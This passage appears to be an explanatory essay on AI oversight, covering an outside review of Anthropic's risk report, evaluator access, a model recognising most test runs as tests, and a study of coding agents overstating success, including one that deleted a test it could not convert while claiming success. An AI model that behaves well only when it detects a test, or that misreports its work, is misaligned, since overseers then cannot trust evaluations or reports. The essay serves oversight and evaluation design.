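There are far fewer evaluation reports than alerts, so experts can review each one fully. The harder problem is what the experts are allowed to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's analysis for METR, an independent evaluation group. The reviewers worked only from the company's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But reviewers in this position can find weak arguments in a report more easily than they can find facts it leaves out.

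Anthropic now plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessors', according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators could then draw their own samples of transcripts instead of relying on the company's selection.

Even with full access, reviewers have to judge how well a test reflects ordinary use. According to ai-monitor, AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized 85% of its test runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them. Suppose an evaluation report describes 1,000 runs without harm. If the model behaves the same everywhere, the rate of harm in similar tasks is probably below 0.3%. If it recognizes 85% of the runs as tests and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 150 are informative, and the rate could be as high as 2%.

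Besides being tested, AI systems increasingly produce research. In the same summary, Anthropic reports that they now lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A supervisor who reads only an agent's final report may think the work went better than it did. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research group Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert.

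Random sampling works well at that rate. If 2% of reports contain a severe overstatement, a reviewer who compares 150 randomly chosen reports with the work behind them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The reviewer has to look at the files and results, because a false statement may be clear and well written. The rate comes from programming sessions and may be higher or lower in safety research. Overstatement may also be harder to recognize in safety research, because an experiment that the agent never tried doesn't leave a visible gap the way a deleted test does in code.
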